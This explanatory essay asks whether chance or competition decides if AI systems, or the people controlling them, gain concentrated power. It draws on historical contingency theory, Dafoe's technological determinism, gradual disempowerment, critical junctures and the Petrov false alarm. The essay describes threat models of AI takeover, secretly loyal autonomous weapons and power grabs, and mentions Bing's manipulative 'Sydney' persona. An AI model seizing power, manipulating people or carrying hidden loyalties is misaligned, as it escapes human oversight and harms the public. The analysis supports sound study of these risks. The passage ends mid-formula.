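# Whether chance and timing decide if AI systems, or the people who control them, gain concentrated power

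## What it means for chance to decide who gains power

Advanced AI could change how power is distributed among people, companies and states, and AI systems could come to hold power themselves. Until now, large undertakings have needed many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. *Extreme power concentration*, by 80,000 Hours, uses these figures to argue that once AI does the work, a small group could carry out its plan without persuading so many people that it is good, or at least tolerable.

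Writers who think AI systems, or the people who control them, could gain concentrated power disagree about how much chance matters. Some expect competition and growing capability to determine the outcome regardless of who is ahead. Others expect it to depend on accidents, such as which company leads in a given year, who holds office, which order an officer refuses, or which system fails first.

The disagreement is hard to follow because people often conflate three questions: who gains power, when they gain it, and whether anyone gains it at all. Chance could strongly affect the answer to one of these and have almost no effect on another.

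### Power, takeover and power grabs

Power is concentrated when so few people or systems hold political, military or economic control that no one else can check it. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, calls this concentration "extreme" only when a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. The world is some way from that. According to the organisation, no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%.

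In an AI takeover, AI systems acting against human wishes gain control that humans cannot take back. In an AI-enabled power grab, a person or small group uses AI that obeys them to seize control of a state or more. The two differ in whether the AI does what some human wants, but the means may be much the same. For example, a fleet of autonomous weapons could carry out a coup because its makers built in a secret loyalty to one official, or because the systems had aims of their own. 80,000 Hours concedes that many scenarios involve some of each.

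A power grab does not have to end in extreme concentration. Someone who captured a single government today would not control every important decision in the world, although capturing a very powerful state that also led in AI would bring them much closer. Concentration can also happen without a power grab. A company or country with a monopoly on the best AI might grow until it was richer than everyone else combined. In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture.

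Two further terms describe how a small difference between rivals could become a large one. An intelligence explosion is rapidly accelerating AI progress caused by AI doing AI research. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals if it chooses to.

Contingency, as the word is used about history, is the degree to which an outcome would have differed if an event that could easily have gone another way had done so. Logicians use the word more loosely, for anything that is true but might have been false, and in that sense practically all of history is contingent.

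### The tape of life

Much of the careful thinking about contingency comes from an argument about fossils. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould considered the many strange animals of the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago, of which only a few lineages survived. One survivor was *Pikaia*, the first known chordate and possibly an ancestor of all vertebrates. Gould suspected that chance, more than better adaptation, decided which ones survived, as in a lottery among forms that were equally fit in different ways. He proposed a thought experiment in which we rewind the tape of life to some point in the past and let it run again, and he expected the result to look radically different from the original.

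Gould described the experiment in two inconsistent ways. Sometimes the tape restarts from an identical point, but in other versions the experimenter first makes a small change to an early event. The philosopher of biology John Beatty used this inconsistency in *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006) to distinguish an unpredictability version of contingency from a causal-dependence version.

In the unpredictability version, the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, so the starting conditions are not sufficient to bring about the one that occurs. Examples include the lottery among Cambrian animals and a race between two equally good AI laboratories in which either could make a breakthrough.

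Causal dependence means that an outcome depends on the particular past that led to it. Beatty contrasts this with a marble at the bottom of a bowl. The marble could have rolled there from anywhere inside the lip, so you can't tell from its position where it began. Whales, however, still show signs of their past. They have no legs, like fish, but they have rudimentary pelvises because they descend from four-legged animals. That ancestry limited the variations on which natural selection could work. Similarly, a state whose army runs on one company's AI models may face different dangers from a state that bought from several, long after everyone has forgotten why it signed the contract.

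The two versions are compatible, and Beatty combines them. He calls a sequence of events historically contingent when its earlier states were necessary, or nearly necessary, for the outcome but not sufficient for it.

A third idea is sensitivity to small changes, which is central to the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem's account. In *Historical Contingency* (1997), she proposed that an outcome's contingency rises in direct proportion to its sensitivity to initial conditions, and that its necessity rises as that sensitivity falls. Maar (2014), in *Possible Uses of Counterfactual Thought Experiments in History*, spells out the definition. A cause is necessary for a type of event if it leads to that type of event in all of a range of different circumstances. A cause is contingent if it leads to widely dissimilar results in circumstances that differ only slightly. Death is at the necessary extreme,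 since every possible course of a life leads to it, but most real cases fall between the two extremes.

*Gouldian arguments and the sources of contingency*, a paper on the same debate, also lists sensitivity to initial conditions, path dependence and stochasticity as separate reasons why life could have evolved differently. These can occur separately. A coin toss that nobody acts on is unpredictable but has no consequences. A fully deterministic system, such as an idealised model of the weather, can be extremely sensitive to small changes. A government's decision to merge all its country's AI projects could shape everything afterwards, even if the decision were large and expected.

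### Luck in the cause, size of the effect

A bacterial experiment comes close to an actual replay. Beatty's *Replaying Life's Tape – No Miracles Required*, a later essay for the palaeontology blog *Extinct*, describes how the biologist Richard Lenski and his colleagues raised twelve cloned populations of *E. coli* in identical conditions. The growth medium contained citrate, a food they could not use. After 30,000 generations none of the populations had evolved the ability to use it, but by generation 31,500 one had.

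That result alone could have come from a rare mutation that the other eleven populations would eventually undergo as well. But the team had frozen samples every 500 generations, so it could thaw the successful population's ancestors and rerun their evolution. The ability to use citrate arose repeatedly, because a series of chance changes had already made this lineage ready for the final steps. The twelve populations had diverged from identical starts, yet reruns from a later point in one of them kept giving the same result. The odds of an outcome can therefore depend heavily on where the replay starts.

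Beatty also explains why it matters whether one replays the past or alters it. If someone deliberately removed *Pikaia* and no vertebrates followed, this would show that *Pikaia* mattered, but not whether it had survived by luck. In Beatty's view, the experiment obscures that question, because the experimenter makes the change that chance was supposed to produce. Arguments about AI often have the same gap. "Had another company led, the result would have been different" is a claim about the size of an effect. It supports a conclusion about chance only when combined with the claim that another company could easily have led.

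Chance in this sense does not require the universe to be random. In *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?*, the philosopher Joseph Martin (2013) distinguishes two claims that the word "unpredictable" can cover. Indeterminist contingency is the claim that history itself contains randomness. Incompleteness contingency is the claim that some stated set of causes is not enough to fix the outcome, although other causes may do so. Someone who says that capability and competition cannot predict who will control advanced AI needs only the second, weaker claim. The missing causes might be ordinary ones, like a chief executive's temperament or the date of an election.

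Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, goes further than Martin and sets determinism almost entirely aside. He asks whether historically possible paths converge or diverge, where a path is historically possible if nothing in our description of the situation rules it out. If we describe the situation only as an attempt to kill Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914, his survival was possible. What we know of ancient Rome, however, rules out Caesar wearing a watch. Even in a deterministic universe, we can therefore ask whether the First World War also happens in nearby histories where the archduke lived.

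This version seems more useful for questions about power. Researchers can look for forces that make different histories converge or diverge, but they can't find out whether the universe is deterministic by studying AI companies. This version also clears up the common misunderstanding that contingent outcomes have no causes or that historians can't explain them.

### Who, when and whether

Martin wrote about the history of science, where people dispute whether a successful science was bound to arrive at roughly our theories. His main complaint is that people argue about how much contingency there is before saying what is contingent, and on what. His examples carry over well to the question of who gains power. The Bragg family, pioneers of X-ray crystallography, might have taken up sheep shearing, and the story of how scientists found the structure of DNA would have gone differently. The United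 States might have built its Superconducting Super Collider and found the Higgs boson earlier than Europe did. A firm believer in the inevitability of science can accept all of this, because such events change how or when scientists reach a result without settling whether they were bound to reach it.

The same pattern appears among the *Anolis* lizards of the Caribbean, which Beatty discusses as a natural experiment. Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico share no *Anolis* species. Yet each island has a short-legged lizard that creeps along twigs and a longer-legged one that runs on tree trunks and the ground. Different species fill the same roles on each island. If concentrated power is a role of this kind, accidents may decide who fills it and when, without affecting whether somebody does.

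Who leads a country seems to matter more in some historical cases than in others. Maar cites an essay by Diane Kunz on whether the United States would have taken over the fighting in Vietnam had Kennedy lived and won the 1964 election. Kunz concludes that it very probably would have, so the war looks fairly insensitive to who was president. Maar contrasts this with an essay on the Soviet Union without Gorbachev, according to which the individual mattered a great deal because a more cynical leader would have kept the system going for longer. Maar warns that both examples are simplifications, with countless variables for which no evidence survives.

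Whether an outcome looks contingent also depends on how one describes it. Mark Antony's choices may have depended on his passion for Cleopatra, but many separate chains of causes led towards an event of the type "the fall of the Roman Republic". In the same way, many small accidents could prevent "the head of this company controls the government by 2035", but a single accident is far less likely to prevent "somebody, at some time, uses AI to gain power that no one can check". A writer can therefore make chance look decisive or trivial by choosing a narrower or wider description. Ben-Menahem's *If counterfactuals were excluded from historical reasoning* (2016) argues that claims about contingency, though sensitive to description, are objective, and that evidence can confirm or disconfirm them. But people debating such a claim have to keep to the same description.

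### Three laboratories

A small calculation shows how much the answers to these questions can differ. Suppose three laboratories are equally likely to lead in AI at the moment that matters. In world A, power becomes concentrated with probability 0.3 whichever laboratory leads. In world B, the probability is 0.9 if the first laboratory leads and zero otherwise.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
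| First laboratory leads | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Second laboratory leads | 0.3 | 0 |
| Third laboratory leads | 0.3 | 0 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Someone who does not yet know the leader should put the probability of concentrated power at 0.3 in both worlds. The worlds differ in how much the leader's identity matters, and this can be measured. If the outcome is scored 1 when power becomes concentrated and 0 when it does not, the variance of the score is the probability multiplied by its complement, or 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. This is the total uncertainty, and it is the same in both worlds.

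The share of the variance that the leader's identity explains depends on how far the probability moves, on average, once we know who leads. In world A it does not move, so the leader's identity explains none of the variance. In world B it rises by 0.6 if the first laboratory leads and falls by 0.3 if either of the other two does. The squares of these three shifts are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.09. Their average is 0.18, which is about 86% of the total variance of 0.21. The remaining 0.03 comes from the uncertainty that persists when the first laboratory leads, since power then stays dispersed one time in ten.

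This ratio is a standard measure of explained variance. Its use on this question is an illustration only, because nobody knows the real probabilities.

Suppose also that only the leader can end up holding the power. In world A, each laboratory then has a one-in-ten chance of holding it. The lottery over the lead determines which laboratory would hold concentrated power, but does not affect whether power becomes concentrated. In world B, only the first laboratory can ever hold concentrated power, so the lottery largely determines whether anyone does.

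The measure also reflects Beatty's point about luck. If the probabilities of world B stay the same but the first laboratory has a 98% chance of leading, the outcome depends on the leader exactly as much as before, but the leader's identity explains only about 15% of the variance, because there was little luck in who led. A score of zero, as in world A, rules out only the factor being tested. The whole variance of 0.21 remains unexplained, and an election or a refused order might account for most of it. As Martin insists, one has to say what the outcome is contingent on.

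### The views and the disputes

Writers on AI and power give three main answers to whether chance decides who gains it. Some hold that competition decides, because rivalry and growing capability push towards much the same result whatever accidents happen. Others hold that single events and individuals decide, above all at critical junctures, which are short periods when choices are unusually open and have lasting effects. A third group holds that the outcome is open now but will later become impossible to change, because of path dependence (later states depend on the order of early events) and eventually lock-in, a sharp and lasting fall in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out.

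They disagree on four questions. When small groups seized large states in the past, did they succeed because of luck or because of conditions that recur? Could a small lead or a short delay determine who gains power from AI? Do accidents and warnings change the course of AI development, or does it soon return to its earlier path? If chance matters a great deal, does that make an AI takeover more likely, less likely, or neither?

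## The view that competition decides, whatever the accidents

People who think competition decides expect accidents to affect how advanced AI develops, but not the eventual outcome. The political scientist Allan Dafoe made a general argument of this kind in his doctoral thesis and a 2015 paper, some years before he became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. He was writing about technological determinism, a family of claims that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society to a degree that people don't choose. Earlier determinists wrote as if technology had a will of its own, and critics asked where this force could be found in actual decisions. Dafoe tried to supply the missing mechanism with his argument about competition.

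### How rivalry narrows the choices

A new technology makes something possible, but nobody has to use it. Then one group does, and becomes richer or stronger in war. Its neighbours must either adopt the technology themselves or lose trade, land or independence to those who have. The technology spreads in both cases. Historians who oppose determinism like to say that technology "merely opens the door". In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe replied that military and economic competition forces people through the door.

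He thinks this pressure constrains choices least when they are small in scale and short-term. A few people deciding what to build this week can do more or less what they like. If they want their way of living to spread, they need resources and so have to compete economically. A whole society also has to survive its neighbours' armies, and over the longest periods it must not destroy the environment it depends on.

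Actual defeats can be rare because governments try to foresee which policies would leave them vulnerable, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing a series of planes. Dafoe, drawing on the historian Thomas Hughes, gives the example of Britain, which long had small local electricity systems. These arguably suited its taste for local democracy, but it moved to a national grid when the pressure of war made their costs excessive.

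Accidents could matter little in such a process. Suppose some states adopt a technology, and the ratio of their resources to everyone else's then rises by 10% a year. If the adopters begin with 1% of all resources, they hold half after about 48 years and 99% after about 96. An accident that halved their starting share would delay each point by about seven years but would not change the outcome.

This illustration is not part of Dafoe's theory, and it assumes that the adopters keep their advantage. If they lose it, the pressure on everyone else disappears too. In the case Dafoe studied most closely, a country escaped that pressure for a very long time.

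### Japan before and after Perry

Dafoe's example of a society that deliberately turned away from a useful technology is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed it for about 250 years. The Japanese had cannon and firearms when the period began. In Dafoe's account, the government gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the country had lost the skill. It also restricted contact with foreigners and their technology for more than two centuries.

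In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived in Japan to open it to trade. His steamships moved against the wind without sails. He showed what his cannon could do to the shore, and gave the Japanese white flags to signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop. He told them he would return in a year, with more ships, to complete the negotiations.

Fifteen years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration of 1868, which established a new government under the emperor. The new leaders sent people abroad to learn all they could about Western industry. Within several decades, Japan was strong enough to fight the United States and Britain for control of Asia.

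Perry looks replaceable. European powers also had steamships, and they were already sailing the region and forcing their way into China. If his squadron had sunk on the way, another navy would probably have made similar demands before long. It is hard to think of any accident in the 1850s that would have let Japan keep its old way of life for another two centuries.

However, Japan had already kept it for two centuries. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that this was possible only because Japan is an island. On the steppes of Asia, the fear of invasion would have been far more pressing. A determinist can reply that the sea only delayed Japan's industrialisation. That is true, but the delay meant that several generations lived their whole lives under the shoguns.

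The mechanism also leaves much of the outcome open. China met Western naval power earlier than Japan did, in the Opium Wars, and the two countries then modernised in very different ways. This is consistent with Dafoe's theory, in which a society can either adopt or lose ground. But we can't use the theory to predict which of these a particular country will do, or who will govern it afterwards. Rival groups in Japan fought over how to respond, and steam power did not require the response to involve an emperor.

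There is also some reason to doubt the familiar story of Japan's opening, in which Perry opened an isolated, despotic country that then became a modern state. The historian Smith calls this story a mythology in *Five Myths About Early Modern Japan*. If Japan was less isolated than this story suggests, it is a weaker example of a society that opted out, and Perry's arrival was a less abrupt change. Dafoe says he finds the case compelling partly because most others are messier. Elsewhere, people anticipate outside threats or imitate richer neighbours, which makes it hard to tell what forced a change. One unusually clear case shows that the mechanism can operate, but we can't tell from it how often that happens.

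### Ideas that waited for cheap computers

Dafoe makes a related argument about AI. Researchers knew how to train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors, long before computing became cheap enough for the method to have much impact.

He then argues that even if nobody had thought of the method in time, somebody would probably have found it and noticed how useful it was once computing was cheap, because any doctoral student could then try things out. In his view, the breakthrough could not have come much earlier and was unlikely to come much later.

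The argument depends less on war and trade than the Japanese case does. It requires only that many people are searching and can test what they find, which seems true of AI research now. But there may be a selection effect, because we know about the ideas that people found when computing became cheap and cannot count those that nobody has tried.

Dafoe gives a rough estimate of the delay for another method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers worried about the safety of advanced AI developed it. If they had not existed, he suggests, the method might have come two years later, when companies found that they could not sell assistants without something like it. Two years is far shorter than the Tokugawa period, but in a close race between AI companies it might be long enough to change who is ahead. An accident could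 therefore affect who controls a technology without changing whether it eventually arrives.

### The objection that people choose

When Dafoe began his doctorate at Cornell, his department regarded technological determinism as a straw man that no serious scholar believed. Social constructivism, the school that had replaced it, studies how specific people settled on their designs. Early bicycles and aeroplanes took many forms, their makers disagreed about what they were for, and many designs led nowhere. At this level of detail, technology looks like the work of people with ideas and interests who could have decided otherwise.

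Constructivists also object to determinism on moral and political grounds. STS Infrastructures' *What three (or more) quotes capture the critical import of the text?* (2019) quotes a scholar in the field who complains that determinism leaves no space for human choice and absolves people of responsibility for the technologies they make. Dotson (2015) treats determinism's antidemocratic slant as well recognised, and asks how citizens come to believe that some technologies are unavoidable. In the case of AI, an executive who says that someone else will build a dangerous system anyway has an excuse for building it, and if every executive says so, the prediction comes true.

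Dafoe replies that each side's methods lead it to its conclusion. Scholars who study meetings and workshops tend to find that individuals matter, while those who study centuries tend to find patterns that no individual controlled. He compares the constructivists to scientists who explain waves by wind and thrown stones. A colleague notices that the water is highest when the moon is overhead, and the others would be wrong to dismiss this pattern because she cannot say how the moon moves the sea. Similarly, war is rare in any one workshop or year but very common over the whole of history, so someone who looks closely at a short period will seldom see its effects.

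He answers the moral objection by saying that people who want to change history need an accurate picture of where their effort will count. If the system fully offsets their effort in one place, they would do better to work somewhere else. This seems right, but it does little to address the executive's excuse, because in that case the belief that the outcome is inevitable is part of what makes it hard to avoid.

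Dafoe's appeal to anticipated threats also creates a methodological problem, which he acknowledges. If officials adopt a technology because they imagine losing a war without it, a constructivist can say that an ideology of national greatness drove them. One way to separate the two explanations would be to look at societies whose leaders misjudged their situation. If competition is the cause, societies that ignored genuine threats should have lost ground, whatever their leaders believed.

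Wiblin also doubted that military competition shapes policy much today. Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and it does not set its housing policy for fear of a French invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined greatly, though he thinks arguments about national security still influence domestic politics. How strong the mechanism is therefore depends on the period and the technology. It is plausibly strong for AI, because AI is useful in both war and business.

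The question of who controls AI falls between the two scales. It may involve a few companies over a few years, which is closer to what constructivists study than to the history of whole civilisations. Dafoe himself told 80,000 Hours that in pivotal moments a lot depends on the ideas and character of key individuals, and gave this as a reason for joining DeepMind.

### Losing influence without a coup

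*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence through competition even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. In the paper's account, economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because they needed people to run. As AI becomes able to do the same work better or more cheaply, they stop depending on people, and those who keep humans in their roles out of principle lose to competitors who replace them.

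Most people can buy things because somebody pays for their work. Wages have made up about 60% of output in the United States for over a century, and consumer spending about 70%. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that let AI make decisions about investment and supply to beat firms that insist on close human oversight. A firm can copy an AI worker for the price of the computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train, and employing one brings payroll taxes and safety rules. People who expect AI to take a job also stop training for it, which speeds up automation. In their simple model, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages early on would therefore not count against the theory, which makes it harder to test in time.

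Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. Even dictators need soldiers and police officers, who may refuse an order. A government that automates this work can gain on its rivals, save money and avoid officials who build their own power bases. Elections might continue while AI systems drafted the laws and AI policing stopped protests before they grew. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and so have less need to please the people they govern.

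That comparison supports the argument only in part. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, though it is an imperfect test because it still taxes its citizens. Institutions that form while a state depends on its people may outlast that dependence.

The argument about culture borrows from biology. Beliefs and practices spread from person to person, and those that severely harmed their hosts tended to disappear along with them. AI systems that write, recommend and consume material could keep an idea circulating without any human host. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, which did little harm. Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile and sometimes manipulative persona called Sydney. News stories and posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in models from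 other companies. People adopt AI systems willingly because they can offer unlimited patience and affection, and once enough of social life passes through AI, people who stay out are at a disadvantage.

The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart of a similar path, from capable AI to its widespread use, then to job losses and finally to people who cannot afford to survive. It also describes small disruptions that weaken society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. Chance may determine which event that is, but by then many others would have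 had the same effect.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the three systems would keep one another in check. If AI takes people's jobs, the state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on the state just as it stopped depending on them. Companies that grow rich from AI can also spend their money on lobbying and advertising, which spreads trouble in the economy to politics and culture. Kulveit and colleagues do not claim that this is certain. They propose ways to measure and protect human influence, but say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop the process.

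### Whether people would resist

The most direct criticism of this argument is that it leaves out resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios describe a society sliding into disaster while its people look on. These scenarios include plenty of positive feedback, in which a change causes more of the same, but no negative feedback, in which a change provokes opposition to itself. He thinks they lack social mechanisms, the recurring processes by which people interpret a technology, organise around it and alter its course.

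Interpretation matters because people act on what they believe. If enough customers believe their bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, the public's response to AI will depend on what people think AI is doing to them as well as on what it does. People whose livelihoods depend on AI may form blocs, and others may organise against it. Jedlička expects professionals who lose their work to be better placed to organise than earlier displaced workers, citing the 2023 contract campaign by Hollywood writers, who demanded rules on the use of AI. He also expects the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform, worldwide loss of influence less likely.

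His main proposal is that the decisive break may come before superhuman AI does, when people react to the prospect of it strongly enough to redirect its development. He calls this a social singularity. A prediction that competition will lead everyone to the same outcome could then help prevent that outcome by alarming enough people.

The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask why people would not notice and coordinate, and give reasons why these defences might fail. It is stronger against what they say about revolt. They expect AI policing to make protest ineffective, but the public might react long before a government had AI police.

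The historical evidence is mixed. Jedlička mentions the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, but he grants that their direct impact was often short-lived. These episodes fit Dafoe's theory at least as well, since the machines spread despite the resistance. Marxism is a better example for Jedlička. Marx's account of industrial society became the ideology of movements that helped bring about the great conflicts of the twentieth century. Industry spread under both communist and capitalist governments, but who held power over it differed enormously.

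Jedlička also admits that his mechanisms are not yet a method for building scenarios, and that a failed uprising might strengthen the existing order. Events could follow the gradual path for years before unrest interrupted it. He gives good reasons to expect more than one path but does not show how most of them would end.

### Knowing the end without knowing the path

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the outcome is easier to predict than the path to it. They say that if anyone builds AI far more capable than humans with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone, whoever builds it. In a passage quoted in Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, they compare this to a melting ice cube. Nobody can calculate the path of each molecule, but almost all paths lead to melted ice. They think successful forecasting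 means finding the questions about the future that are easy in this way.

Quirk likes this as a starting point but thinks the comparison hints at the certainty of a natural law, and guesses that Yudkowsky and Soares, though very confident, are not quite that confident. Such certainty would be hard to justify, because nobody can count AI futures the way physicists can count the possible arrangements of the molecules, where the melted ones vastly outnumber the rest. Yudkowsky and Soares have to rely on further arguments, chiefly that developers do not know how to give an AI the aims they intend, and that humans would lose a conflict with a much more capable AI. If either claim is wrong, many paths lead to other outcomes.

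Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, say they looked in the book for evidence that matched its title and found none. They have an interest in the matter, because they are defending their own company's work against people who say it will destroy the world, but the point about testing does not depend on who makes it. People who are confident about how AI development will end should be able to name some intermediate signs that would differ if they were wrong. Even an ice cube shrinks visibly before it is gone, and an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can usually say where it will appear in the sky next month.

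Yudkowsky and Soares are also less fatalistic than the ice cube comparison suggests. Their prediction applies only if someone builds such a system, and they want governments to stop anyone from doing so. They think it hardly matters who builds it, but that people can still prevent it from being built. Competition makes prevention harder, because each company or state can expect a rival to go ahead if it stops.

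### From adoption to concentrated power

Even if competition ensures that advanced AI spreads, a few people or systems need not end up with unchecked control. Dafoe's mechanism explains why a state must have such technology, but not why only one state would have it. Firearms, steam engines and electricity spread to many rival states, and their rivalry helped stop any one state from ruling the others.

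Gradual disempowerment could take power from humans without any particular person or AI system gaining it. Kulveit and colleagues note that economists often worry about AI concentrating power in a small group of humans, and they add the possibility that humans hand much of it over to AI systems. Those systems might number in the millions, belong to competing firms and states, and have no common plan. Yudkowsky and Soares do predict that control ends up in one place, but their prediction assumes an enormous gap in capability, which competition alone does not produce.

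Competition leads to concentration only if success makes later success easier. If all the adopters grow at the same rate, their shares never change, but if the largest always grows a little faster than the rest, it eventually holds almost everything. In that case, whoever was largest at the start wins, and a small early accident could have decided who that was. This applies to AI provided that a lead lasts long enough to grow.

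Concentrated power would also remove the competitive pressure that, on this view, produces it. The Tokugawa shoguns could give up guns because they had no serious rival at home and the sea kept foreign armies away. A government, company or AI system that had defeated all its rivals would have the same freedom, with no outside power coming to threaten it, and we could no longer use competition to predict what it would do.

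## The view that single events and individuals decide

Other writers accept that competition limits what states and companies can do, but think these limits sometimes loosen enough for a few people to choose between very different futures.

The idea is old. As the economists Jones and Olken recount in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Thomas Carlyle saw history largely as the work of great individuals, while Tolstoy thought that such figures had little influence on the events that made them famous. The sociologist Max Weber thought that a leader's personality could matter a great deal, but only where bureaucracy and tradition did not constrain the leader.

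Much of the evidence favours Weber, so the best case for this view is conditional. Chance can decide who gains power from AI even if individuals don't matter everywhere, as long as a few of them are free of the usual constraints when the important choices come.

### Finding a critical juncture without hindsight

The political scientists Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, define a critical juncture as a relatively short period when people's choices are much more likely to affect a particular outcome than before or afterwards. The period must be short compared with the process it starts, so a decade could be a juncture for an outcome a century later but not for one the following year.

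A critical juncture is specific to an institution. A crisis may remake a country's political parties without changing its constitution. Similarly, a fight over an AI company could decide who runs it without changing which country leads in AI.

A sudden change is not necessarily a juncture. When pressure builds for years and passes a threshold, the change may come quickly, but nobody has unusual power over it at that point. If humans lost their influence in the gradual way that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the last step might look dramatic but still be a tipping point of this kind.

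Economists who study path dependence often trace an outcome to many tiny accidents. Brian Arthur imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers drift towards one side of the road, partly because of chance events such as dogs running in front of them. Capoccia and Kelemen object that this leaves out power. Paris introduced a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests then spread the French practice across much of Europe. Capoccia and Kelemen expect that in most political junctures, too, a few powerful people direct events.

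Hindsight can mislead here, because a historian who works backwards from a great change will always find some decision shortly before it. Capoccia and Kelemen therefore leave change out of their definition of a critical juncture and tell researchers to include near misses, in which people seriously considered an alternative but the old arrangement survived. Capoccia had done this in a study of European democracies between the world wars, which covered crises that democracy survived as well as those that destroyed it. Such comparisons also help researchers judge what would have happened otherwise, because leaders in one country may have taken the option that leaders in another rejected. The cases are not fully independent, though, since politicians in later crises could learn from earlier ones.

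A researcher testing a counterfactual has to work out which options the people involved had at the time, which they discussed, and how narrowly they rejected them. Records often cover the rejected options as well as the chosen one. A good counterfactual also changes as little of the history as possible, and its supposed effects follow soon enough that few other things would have intervened. "What if the committee had voted the other way?" can pass this test, but "What if nobody had invented the computer?" changes too much of the history.

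Capoccia and Kelemen also suggest a way to compare junctures. Let p₀ be the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and p₁ its probability afterwards. Let T₀ be the length of the juncture, and T₁ the time from its end to the outcome. Then:

criticalness = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − ln p₁) × ln(T₁ / T₀)

The score is higher when the juncture makes the outcome much more likely, leaves it close to certain, or is short but takes effect much later. If leaders spend a month on a decision that raises the probability of a coup from 0.1 to 0.6, and the coup comes five years later, the score is about 1.35. A decision that takes an hour, raises the probability from 0.9 to 0.95 and comes five hours before the coup scores about 0.08.

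They offer the formula as an aid to thought and do not expect historians to calculate scores. It would work badly for some AI scenarios. If a committee took a week to make a decision that raised the probability of an AI takeover from 0.1 to 0.9, and the takeover followed a week later, the decision would have mattered enormously but would score zero, because the logarithm of one is zero.

According to *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, research on critical events lacks a theory of causality, so it is hard to know exactly what researchers mean when they call an event a critical juncture for some outcome. A formula makes the claim more precise, but a historian still has to estimate the probabilities by judging what would likely have happened without the event.

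### Petrov and the false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow, where his job was to check Soviet satellite warnings of nuclear attack. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then reported four more launches.

There were no missiles. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) suggest in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the sun, a satellite and high clouds above an American missile base in Montana had happened to line up, so that the clouds reflected enough sunlight to look like the hot gas from a rocket. The Soviet Union had added the satellites to its warning system only that year.

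Petrov did not know any of this, but he had learned in training that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles. The alarm showed only five, and radar had not confirmed the launches, so he decided that the alarm was false. Forden and colleagues write that he took no action, whereas Korducki (2025) reports in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* that he called his commanders and told them the alarm was false.

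In the popular version of the story, Petrov saved the world. The false alarm came at a dangerous time. Earlier that month, Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, and Soviet leaders feared that an upcoming NATO exercise was cover for an attack.

Pavel Podvig, who co-wrote the 2000 account, doubts that Petrov prevented a war. He told Korducki that nobody would have launched anything based on that information. The alert went automatically to higher command centres, and Petrov could neither order a launch nor stop one. If his superiors had believed the alert, they would first have issued a preliminary command, which only made it possible to transmit a launch order. They would have fired only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil.

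This is a strong objection to the popular story. It is weaker against the claim that Petrov made a disaster less likely, because procedures show what officials planned to do, not what frightened leaders would have done after a mistaken confirmation. It is also unclear how much depended on Petrov himself, since another officer with the same training might have noticed that five missiles were too few for a real attack.

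The 1983 false alarm was a matter of luck, but Podvig disputes how much it affected events. One person's decision matters less when many others still have to act before anything irreversible happens. Several people stood between Petrov and a launch, which is reassuring about 1983 but not about a system in which software had replaced them.

### When leaders die in office

Single stories can't show how often individuals matter, so Jones and Olken studied the question statistically, using the economic growth of countries whose leaders had died.

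We can't measure leaders' effect on growth simply by comparing growth under different leaders, because growth also affects who is in power. Voters tend to re-elect governments in good times, and coups are less common when the economy is growing fast. But when a leader dies of natural causes or in an accident, the timing has little to do with the economy. Jones and Olken therefore studied leaders of 130 countries who died in office in these ways between 1945 and 2000. One Australian prime minister drowned while skin-diving, and a prime minister of Sri Lanka was thrown from a horse. They left out assassinations, since a country's troubles might have provoked them. This gave them 57 deaths with enough data on growth.

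For each death, they compared average growth over the five years before with average growth over the five years after, and left out the year itself. Such averages differ anyway, so they asked whether the differences were larger than usual. Their measure, J, is the variance of these changes divided by the variance one would expect if leaders had no effect:

J = 1 + Tθ²(1 − ρ) / σ²

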